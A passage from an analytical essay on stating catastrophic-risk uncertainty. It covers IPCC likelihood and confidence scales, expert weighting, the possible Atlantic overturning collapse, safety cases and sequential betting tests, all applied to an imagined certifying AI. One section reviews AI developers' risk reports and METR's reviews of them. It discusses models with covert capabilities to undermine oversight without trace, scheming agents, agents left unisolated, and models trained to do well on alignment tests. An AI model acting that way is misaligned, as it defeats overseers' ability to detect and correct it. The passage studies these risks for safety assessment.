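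Under IPCC guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence in it is high or very high, and then they needn't state the confidence. They haven't always followed this rule, and the Fifth Assessment called a climate sensitivity above 6 °C "very unlikely" with only medium confidence. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or can't be measured, authors should assign neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. They should instead describe the evidence and the level of agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on.

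Many unprecedented catastrophes belong in that last group, so a certifying AI that followed the IPCC's rules would often have to withhold the number its approval depends on.

The likelihood words are also too coarse for bounding the probability of catastrophe. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers a probability of 1 in 200 as well as a nuclear standard of 1 in 10,000 per year and an aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Authors can give a number instead, which is the preferred option in the guidance when they have enough information.

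Under another rule in the guidance, authors should assess two findings separately when one depends on the other. This rule would suit a certifying AI well. The certificate for the gas plant gave a probability of four in ten million if the grid behaves no worse than the model. Under this rule, engineers would also have to state how good the evidence for that condition is.

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its Sixth Assessment, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

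### How experts widen the models' ranges

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

The IPCC also allows for errors in the models. In its Fifth Assessment, 90% of the CMIP5 spread for late-century warming under the highest emissions lay between 2.6 and 4.8 °C. The report called this range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%.

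That demotion matters most in the tails. If warming follows a normal distribution and "likely" means exactly 66%, the standard deviation becomes 1.7 times as large, and the probability of more than 6 °C rises from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 43. Suppose an AI certifying a grid made the same correction to a quantity that was five standard deviations from a dangerous level under its model. The estimated risk would rise from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 540.

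The habit seems worth copying, but experts chose the factor of 1.7 for one case, so it can't be assumed to apply to others. Stretching a distribution also can't represent a mechanism that the model leaves out. The Sixth Assessment handled one such mechanism, the breakup of ice sheets, separately in its sea level projections. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, then added, with low confidence and without assigning a likelihood, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because scientists don't understand the breakup well enough.

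### How readers misread the words

In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and co-authors asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The study covered 25 samples of people in 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. Readers generally placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely", for example, to mean something less probable. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart, but it didn't eliminate the misreadings.

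Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Two people could therefore read the same certificate differently if one pictured a brief outage and the other a national blackout. A certifying AI can avoid much of this by giving operators the numerical probability it has already computed.

### Confidence as nested sets of probabilities

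The IPCC guidance doesn't explain how a decision-maker should use a confidence level. In 2017, Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed representing an expert's belief as nested credal sets. The smallest set contains the probabilities that the expert considers most credible, and each larger set includes more. The expert can be more confident in a claim that holds for every probability in a larger set, so for the same evidence, greater confidence requires a wider range of probabilities.

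The stakes then determine which set to use. Suppose operators would save £20,000 by switching off the gas plant, and engineers state the highest probability of an outage at three levels of confidence. A local outage would cost £10 million and a national blackout £1 billion. For simplicity, the same probabilities apply to both:

| Confidence | Highest probability | Expected loss, local outage | Expected loss, national blackout |
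|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | £100 | £10,000 |
| High | 1 in 10,000 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Very high | 1 in 100 | £100,000 | £10 million |

If operators require medium confidence when only a local outage is possible, the worst expected loss is £100, so they switch the plant off. If they require high confidence when a national blackout is possible, the worst expected loss is £100,000, so they leave it on. With an ordinary calculation at medium confidence, they would have switched it off in both cases, because the worst expected loss from a blackout would have been £10,000, which is still less than the saving.

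Matching the required confidence to the stakes has an advantage over using a single worst-case radius, because minor decisions don't have to meet a standard meant for disasters. But somebody has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, which is a value judgement about caution, and also what range to attach to each level of confidence. For a catastrophe without precedent, the range at "very high" confidence may be so wide that no action meets the standard, and engineers have little evidence for narrowing it.

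### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for checking whether experts' ranges deserve trust. Each expert first answers "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, the true values should fall below, between and above these three figures 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are these ideal shares and $s_i$ the shares actually observed over $N$ questions, the method computes

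$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

which is $2N$ times the KL divergence between the two. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts with very low scores get no weight.

Experts' weights can differ greatly. Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. For the first, the true values fall into the four bins 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, giving a score of about 0.62. For the second, they fall into each bin 5 times, so half lie outside what should be a 90% range, and the score is about 0.00014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 4,000 times the weight of the second.

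Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and co-authors used the method in 2019 to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. They questioned 22 experts. For a world 5 °C warmer, the combined median for 2100 was 51 cm and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. With melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater included, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise exceeded 2 metres. The IPCC drew on this study for its low-confidence sea-level projections.

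Critics doubt that performance weighting is better than equal weighting. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that Cooke had scored the combined forecasts on the same seed questions that set the weights, which inflates their scores. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with 33 newer studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, it did better in 26 of the 33. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative, and the combined measure counts both calibration and informativeness.

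That trade is attractive for estimating a useful central range, but less so for bounding a risk, where calibration matters much more than a narrow range. Seed questions also have to resemble the question of interest. An expert who knows how fast a glacier moved last year may be no better than others at judging whether an ice sheet will collapse, and no set of seed questions can include catastrophes that have never happened.

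### How AI developers grade catastrophic risk

AI developers also express catastrophic risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) graded four kinds of risk. It rated sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible", for example, and the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the second of these grades includes anything like an IPCC confidence level.

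In August, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here roughly means that a model works towards ends its developers would reject. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

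The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a grade of "very low", though the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. This resembles the IPCC's practice of calling a 90% range "likely", but it merges the likelihood and confidence scales. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the estimated risk went up or the evidence got weaker. thezvi also notes that the grades aren't strictly defined. Another of Anthropic's risk assessments rates a risk "very low, but higher than" before, so the company has needed distinctions within its lowest grade.

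The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is sound only if the arguments don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It calls such capabilities "unlikely", which on the IPCC scale can mean a probability as high as 33%. Even if the probability of such capabilities were only 10%, and the probability of hidden misalignment given those capabilities were also 10%, this possibility alone would add 1 percentage point to the total probability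 of hidden misalignment.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in May that the February report did not adequately support its grade of "very low" for automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

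In a further review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR's October verdict was that the risk is probably low, with limited confidence in that judgement, so expressing it requires both the IPCC's likelihood scale and its confidence scale. The IPCC guidance wouldn't allow authors to report "probably low" as a plain likelihood. Developers could adopt this much of the system immediately by publishing a range of probabilities for each grade and stating their confidence separately, which would give outsiders something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims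 about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for some months ahead.

### The spread of expert estimates

Experts outside the companies disagree far more widely. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing encouraged alarming answers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) records that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has publicly given both 10% within 20 years and "more than 50%". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, declined to give a number in a recent lecture, but argued that the risk was plausible enough to prepare for, whether it was 5% or 90%.

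Weighting these people by their forecasting record is difficult because a good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI, as a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute showed. "Superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on short-term political and economic questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One such miss doesn't show that the extinction estimates are too low.

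Under the IPCC guidance, a question with limited evidence and low agreement gets no likelihood. That seems right for a scientific summary, but a certifying AI still has to approve or reject, so it needs a rule for acting when experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Averaging the estimates would make the result depend mostly on how many of the invited experts were pessimists.

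### Whether a certifying AI's own confidence can be calibrated

Cooke's method would be easier to apply to an AI than to glaciologists, because an AI can answer a hundred thousand seed questions overnight without first seeing other AIs' answers.

Early tests of language models' calibration gave mixed results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions introduced in January 2025, the leading models got most answers wrong while claiming high confidence, with calibration errors above 70%. The models did better at forecasting. In an October 2025 comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. When outcomes are known within months,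 as they were for OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour, developers can measure the errors and correct for them.

Checking an AI's stated probabilities against outcomes is less informative when the probabilities are very small. Suppose a certifying AI makes 10,000 separate statements that each give a harm a probability of 1%. If it is well calibrated, about 100 of the harms will occur, give or take 10, so the count would probably reveal a true rate of 1.3%. Now suppose each statement gives a probability of one in a million. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that no harm occurs. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the AI stated, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs.

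Developers could reasonably apply a correction calibrated on common events to rare ones only if the same part of the world model predicted both. The same condition applies to weighting models by their past accuracy. Calibration is also an average over the questions asked, so an AI can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the particular actions that a planner's search selects.

A certifying AI could still help with the confidence scale, which calls for reasons rather than a frequency. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure may end up training models to do well on them. People can check such an objection against the training records even if the AI that raised it is poorly calibrated.

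## The possible collapse of Atlantic overturning as a test case

Climate scientists have applied ensembles, model selection, observational constraints and the IPCC's confidence scale to the possible collapse of a system of Atlantic currents. Nobody has measured such a collapse, and researchers disagree about whether global warming could cause one. The case therefore shows how these methods work together when there is no record of past disasters to correct them.

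### How the circulation works and what its collapse would do

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south thousands of metres down. Instruments at 26.5° north have measured the flow since 2004. It averages 16.9 sverdrups (Sv), or about 17 million cubic metres per second, according to Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*

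The circulation partly sustains itself by carrying salt north, which helps the water there sink. If warming, rain or meltwater slows the sinking, less salt arrives and the surface water becomes even lighter. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system can have two stable states, one strong and one weak. It may stay in the weak state even if the original conditions return. A collapse would shift the tropical rains and chill north-west Europe. In one simulation with medium emissions, cold extremes approached −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo, despite global warming.

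### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that no model run showed a collapse by 2100 and called a large abrupt change this century "very unlikely". NOAA's *SAP 3.4*, a US assessment, explicitly based its conclusion on the model results, stating that no comprehensive model projected a collapse and "we therefore conclude that such an event is very unlikely".

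In 2013 the Fifth Assessment kept that phrase, which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of at most 10%. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, say that this judgement, too, rested on the absence of collapses in the projections. In 2021 the Sixth Assessment expressed only "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100.

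None of the newer CMIP6 models showed an abrupt collapse of the circulation this century either, as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The IPCC lowered its confidence from high to medium because it trusted the models less. It suspected that modellers had tuned the circulation to be too stable, and most models left out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland. IPCC guidance generally reserves likelihoods for findings with at least high confidence, so it made sense to drop "very unlikely" as well.

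The confidence level therefore showed that the evidence had become weaker even though the models still gave the same answer, which a likelihood alone would have hidden. But it didn't include a probability, and others supplied one. Keating's explainer says that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale allows a probability of up to 33%. Global Tipping Points' *1.4.2.1 Atlantic circulation* (2023) explains medium confidence as "about 5 on a scale of 1 to 10", which a hurried reader could mistake for an even chance.

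The statement was also narrower than it sounds. The IPCC defines "abrupt" as taking less than about 30 years. A shutdown that began in 2060 and took a century would be neither abrupt nor complete by 2100, so the statement could be true even if the circulation were already failing by then.

### A bias that many models share

One suspected bias concerns fresh water at the southern end of the Atlantic, where observations indicate that the overturning carries it out of the basin. If the circulation weakens, more fresh water stays behind and weakens it further. In a model with salinity errors, the circulation can instead bring fresh water in, so a slowdown makes the Atlantic saltier and tends to correct itself. Drijfhout and colleagues report that many models have a salinity bias that makes the circulation too stable. The absence of collapses in those models is therefore weak evidence of safety,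 and the spread between them does not reflect the error they share.

Other errors may exaggerate the danger. For example, the models seem to be too sensitive to aerosols, so they may overestimate how much the overturning weakens as the air gets cleaner. Drijfhout and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain whether the biases make models underestimate or overestimate the risk.

Mehling and colleagues tested the missing meltwater more directly by adding a high but physically plausible amount to EC-Earth3, a model in which fresh water flows in the observed direction at the southern boundary. Under very high emissions, the meltwater weakened the overturning by only an additional 0.9 Sv on average this century. By 2300, the flow had fallen to about 3.5 Sv, compared with 7.5 Sv without the added meltwater. The decline was still gradual, and it reversed when the researchers lowered carbon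 dioxide.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, reached a similar result with a simulated ice sheet that responds to the climate. In their simulations, the circulation weakened by about 1.6 Sv per degree of warming and fell to 6 Sv at 7 °C. It recovered as the planet cooled, even after 9 °C of warming. This makes the omission of Greenland look less serious than it did in 2021, but they also used a version of EC-Earth3, so the two results are not independent.

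### Two readings of the same generation of models

Two papers published in 2025 drew very different conclusions from CMIP6 models. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined how 34 models responded to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They also examined runs of seven of these models in which 0.3 Sv of fresh water poured into the North Atlantic. Ninety years after the quadrupling, the circulation had weakened by 20% to 81% but had not stopped in any model.

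The reason is that strong winds near Antarctica keep drawing deep water to the surface, and water that rises there has to sink somewhere else. In almost all the models, some of the sinking moved to the Pacific, but not enough to replace the sinking in the Atlantic. Baker and colleagues concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely, but warned that if the models underestimate sinking in the Pacific, they may also underestimate the risk of collapse.

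Drijfhout and colleagues examined climate model runs that continued to 2300 or 2500. Under very high emissions, the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in all nine models. It also shut down in two of nine low-emission runs. Only two models, both from the same family, had long runs with medium emissions. This part of the circulation shut down in 2 of one model's 14 runs, which differed only in their starting conditions, and in none of the other model's five.

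The shutdowns took 50 to 100 years, and in every case deep winter mixing in the northern seas had collapsed by the middle of this century. A run that stops in 2100 can therefore end before the shutdown is visible. Every extended run in which the flow fell below about 10 Sv by 2100 went on to shut down. Drijfhout and colleagues applied that rule to the models that nobody had run further, and estimated the share of all models heading for a shutdown by 2300:

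| Emissions | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Very high | 70% |
| Medium | 37% |
| Low | 25% |

*Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, 2025) replaced the lower figures in the paper's closing paragraph with these. They are shares of an ensemble in which every model counts equally, so they are not probabilities for the real Atlantic.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "collapse". Early in their paper, Baker and colleagues use the word for a flow that falls to zero or reverses. *Author Correction* (Baker, Bell and colleagues 2025) clarifies that their conclusion about this century refers to a flow below 6 Sv. A flow that weakens by 81% has collapsed by the second definition, unless it started above about 32 Sv, but not by the first. Drijfhout and colleagues also find a weak, shallow flow after a shutdown, and describe this as consistent with the earlier paper. The climatologist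 Stefan Rahmstorf, one of their co-authors, complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (Stefan 2025) that the Baker paper's title and the press releases about it were confusing.

The studies differ in what they tested as well as in what they found:

| Study | Conditions | Outcome tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide | Flow stops or reverses | None of 34 models |
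| Drijfhout and colleagues | Very high emissions, beyond 2100 | Deep northern flow shuts down | 9 of 9 models |
| Mehling and colleagues | Very high emissions with Greenland meltwater | Abrupt or irreversible change | Not in this model |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 9 °C of warming, then cooling | Failure to recover | Not in this model |

The ensemble's spread captured only part of this disagreement. Projected weakening by 2100 ranged from 4% to 46% under low emissions and from 17% to 55% under very high emissions. These ranges did not reflect errors common to the models or what would happen after the runs ended. A certifying AI's bound would likewise depend on how its specification defined the harm and how far ahead its world model ran.

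Chance adds further uncertainty even within a single model. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites an experiment in which two of ten runs collapsed. This gives an estimated probability of 20%, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 56%. More runs would narrow the interval, but the result would still be the probability of collapse in the model rather than in the Atlantic.

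### Weights and constraints

No CMIP6 model simulated an abrupt collapse before 2100, so any weighting of the models would have given it a probability of zero.

Scoring models against the past can change estimates of weakening, but scientists don't agree on how the circulation has changed. CMIP5 models simulated a slowdown during the 20th century, while CMIP6 models simulated a strengthening. The IPCC's assessments have also shifted, as McCarthy and Caesar (2023) recount in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*. In 2013 the IPCC found no observational evidence of a long-term decline. In 2019 it had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened, but by 2021 its confidence was low.

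The projected weakening of the overturning still depends on which models are selected. Keating describes a 2020 analysis in which the average weakening by 2100 under low emissions was 24% across all the models but 34% in a "majority cluster". Under very high emissions, the figures were 39% and 45%. A model's place in the majority cluster is poor evidence that it is accurate, because the models may share a bias.

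Observational constraints, which use a relationship across climate models to turn a present-day measurement into a projection, have given conflicting projections of how much the overturning will weaken. David Bonan and co-authors concluded in 2025 that observations imply only limited weakening. A constraint published in 2026 projected a weakening of 51% by 2100 under medium emissions, compared with 29% in the unadjusted models. Guo and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the choice of measurement and method.

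This difference matters for the risk of a later shutdown. If we apply both percentages to today's average flow of 16.9 Sv, a weakening of 29% leaves 12 Sv and one of 51% leaves about 8.3 Sv. Those results fall on opposite sides of 10 Sv, the level below which every extended run shut down. The comparison is rough because the percentages may refer to a different starting period. A user who knew only one of the constraints would have a narrower range but not know that another method contradicted it.

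### Dating a collapse from its warning signs

If models are too stable, researchers can look for signs of instability in measurements. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for this pattern in North Atlantic sea surface temperatures. In a 2023 paper, they extrapolated it to predict a collapse between 2037 and 2109, most likely around the middle of the century.

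Extrapolation of this kind magnifies small errors. Suppose a measure of stability has fallen from 1 to 0.6 over a century and the system tips when it reaches zero. A straight-line projection puts tipping 150 years away. If the true present value is 0.5, the projection falls to 100 years, and if it is 0.7, it rises to about 230. The real decline also may not be linear.

Maya Ben-Yami and co-authors replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to estimate when the circulation might collapse. Niklas Boers, one of the co-authors, told Keating that the circulation has become less stable, but that predicting when it might tip "just doesn't work."

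Much of the problem is the choice of data. Direct measurements cover only about two decades, so the method uses sea surface temperature as a substitute for the flow. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* finds that, in simulations, the link between the two changes in strength as the circulation weakens. A change in temperature fluctuations could therefore reflect a change in that link. Even with direct measurements, a warning could take centuries to detect. In one model described by Global Tipping Points (2023), it appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after 550 years of monitoring.

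Physical warning signs may prove more useful than statistical ones. In a detailed ocean simulation, part of the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026, *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*). Satellites have recorded a northward drift in the same region since 1993, but not a jump. A jump would be a good reason for alarm, but one simulation can't show how often it would be a false alarm.

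### Where the assessment stands in 2026

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether the Atlantic overturning circulation can collapse, has collapsed or will collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), the workshop report, records broad agreement that global warming will weaken the circulation. The participants also agreed that about 20 years of measurements are too few to isolate the human effect, and that statistical early warnings are not yet fit for use on the real ocean. They considered the evidence for total collapses in the distant past less robust than scientists once thought.

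Researchers disagreed about whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850 and whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point. The report's summary gives no probability of collapse.

Estimates of a danger level differ just as widely. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* cites an earlier threshold estimate of 4 °C of warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. A 2025 paper that Keating describes lowers the estimate to about 2.5 °C and says that a collapse could begin as early as 2063 under medium emissions. There may be no fixed threshold, since *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* points to evidence that the speed of warming matters. In Guo and colleagues' model, however, doubling or tripling the emission rate made almost no difference at a given temperature.

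### A storyline in place of a probability

The IPCC did not give governments an upper bound on the probability of collapse. It treated collapse as a "low-likelihood, high-impact" event, which it describes through a storyline, a physically consistent account of how the event could unfold and what would follow. The Sixth Assessment says a collapse would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and the water cycle, but it gives no likelihood for the collapse itself.

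Planners can use such an account to check whether a port, a power system or a farming policy would cope, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing, because that depends on a probability the account doesn't give.

The label also implies a probability that the storyline doesn't support. Drijfhout and colleagues argue that "low-likelihood" no longer fits shares of 25% to 70% and that the IPCC must revise the term in its next assessment. Keating notes that the IPCC was discussing this century, while those shares apply to later years. Both descriptions could therefore be right, but a planner who reads only "low-likelihood" would not learn that the risk may be much higher after 2100.

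Iceland's climate minister said in November 2025 that the country had designated a possible collapse as a national security concern. A UK minister told parliament that the government had "not assessed the effect" of a slowdown or collapse but was monitoring research. The IPCC's statement is compatible with either response because it doesn't give the probability below which a collapse counts as low-likelihood.

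## What a certificate can state when its model is in doubt

The IPCC could describe a collapse of the Atlantic circulation without giving a probability, but a certifying AI has to approve or reject each action, so it needs a number or some substitute for one. It can still make clear that the number describes its model rather than the world, by stating the assumptions behind the number and checking them during the action.

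### A bound with its assumptions attached

Suppose the certifying AI considers switching off the gas plant for an hour. Its model gives unsafe voltage a probability of at most four in ten million, provided three assumptions hold. Engineers estimate how likely each assumption is to be false:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The air stays below 35 °C | 1 in 10,000 |
| The batteries can deliver their rated power | 1 in 10,000 |
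| Below 35 °C, the two transformers fail independently | 1 in 1,000 |

If $p$ is the bound under the assumptions and $q_i$ is the chance that assumption $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p + q_1 + q_2 + q_3,$$

which is about 1 in 830 here. The formula treats harm as certain whenever an assumption fails, and it holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together.

Engineers can also use the list to lower the total. Even if the transformers' failures are linked, each transformer fails on at most 1 day in 1,000, so both can't fail together more often than that. The third assumption then adds only one in a million. Instruments can monitor the other two assumptions. If operators would notice a breach and restart the plant in time in 99 cases out of 100, each of these assumptions also adds one in a million, and the total falls to about 3.4 in a million.

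These reductions need their own evidence. The table also leaves out any assumption that nobody thought of. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a gap, with a 1 in 10 chance of harm if it exists, would add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of harm, far more than everything else combined. The certificate should therefore give a figure or grade for how complete its list of assumptions is, even if that rests mainly on judgement.

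Listed assumptions can also fail. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had not been isolated in July, although their developer had assumed they were. Krentsel and colleagues recommend stating important assumptions explicitly, monitoring them and tracking their versions, because software, hardware and working practices change.

### Safety cases and numerical confidence

Many industries already set out claims and assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a newer method that requires the writers of a safety case to record and respond to "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong.

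*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft of such a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helps to build.

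The draft assigns half of this allowance to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims the company doesn't share. The shares add up to the total because each possible harm belongs to exactly one cause. But the draft lists as an open objection that nobody has derived its headline number or assessed how much confidence it deserves. The case is therefore structured as a conditional certificate but doesn't yet have the evidence for one.

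High confidence in a whole argument is hard to reach when every part has to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. A complete case would have many more parts.

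Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying the confidences in an argument's parts as a general rule, because parts can support a claim in different ways. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis gives 90%. The probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, so together they give 99.5% confidence. In the cyberattack example, however, each step depends on the one before, since someone has to detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then take the AI offline. Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplication was exactly right there.

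Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the assumption that the evidence is independent. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. This seems too severe, because testing alone would still support 95% if the second analysis added nothing. For overall risk, they suggest an equation from international nuclear guidance that matches the one Ord and colleagues used, with separate terms for the cases where the argument is correct and where it is wrong.

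The strongest criticism of such numbers comes from NASA. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed 12 methods and, for nine of them, found examples where the method gave implausible results. In one example, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

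Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject an argument with such a weak premise before calculating anything, and that their formula would give 0.009% anyway. This answers the example, but not the larger complaint that no controlled experiment or historical study has shown confidence figures to be a sound basis for approving critical systems. The new method comes with worked examples but no such study.

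Grading evidence in words avoids false precision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) graded evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. One set of tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that models didn't reliably show certain behaviours in those tests, but only weak support to the more important claim that the models lacked basic awareness of their situation in real use. Nobody can add such grades to a probability, so a certifying AI would need a separate rule, such as rejecting any high-stakes action that depends on a weakly supported assumption.

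### Betting against the model

Operators can test some assumptions as data arrive. One method is to bet imaginary money against the model's predictions, at odds that are fair if the model is right. Large winnings are then evidence that the model is wrong. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this method to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

Suppose the model gives a 50% chance each day, independent of other days, that a transformer will run warmer than 60 °C. A checking program starts with a stake of 1 and each day bets 40% of its current stake that the temperature will exceed 60 °C. A win multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a loss by 0.6. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake is not expected to grow.

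The chance that the stake reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. This follows from Ville's inequality, which the grid certificate also uses.

If the transformer runs warmer than 60 °C on 28 of the first 40 days, the stake is

$$1.4^{28} \times 0.6^{12} \approx 27,$$

and the program raises an alarm. If it does so on 20 of the 40 days, the stake is only 0.03. When the true frequency is 70%, an alarm typically takes a little over five weeks.

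The same method works for any prediction. If the model assigned the observed event probability $p(x)$ and a rival model assigned it $q(x)$, the program multiplies its stake by $q(x)/p(x)$. The average multiplier is again 1 if the first model is right, so engineers can use any rival world model to choose the bets.

Operators can check the stake every day without weakening the guarantee. With an ordinary 5% test, daily checks would eventually lead them to reject even a correct model. The method also works when the model gives only an upper limit. If the limit is that at most half of all days are warm, a bet on warm days is fair at best, so overstating the risk doesn't make false alarms more likely.

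The true rate of false alarms may be below 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that, in some cases, operators who fix an end date in advance can use a threshold below 20 and detect errors sooner. A certificate with an expiry date would already have one.

### Warnings that come too late

Suppose the model says that each of the two transformers independently fails on 1 day in 1,000. In reality, each has a 10% chance of failing on the hottest 1% of days and almost none on other days. A program that bets only on both failing together will lose a little each day and win a lot when they do, so it won't raise an alarm until the blackout happens.

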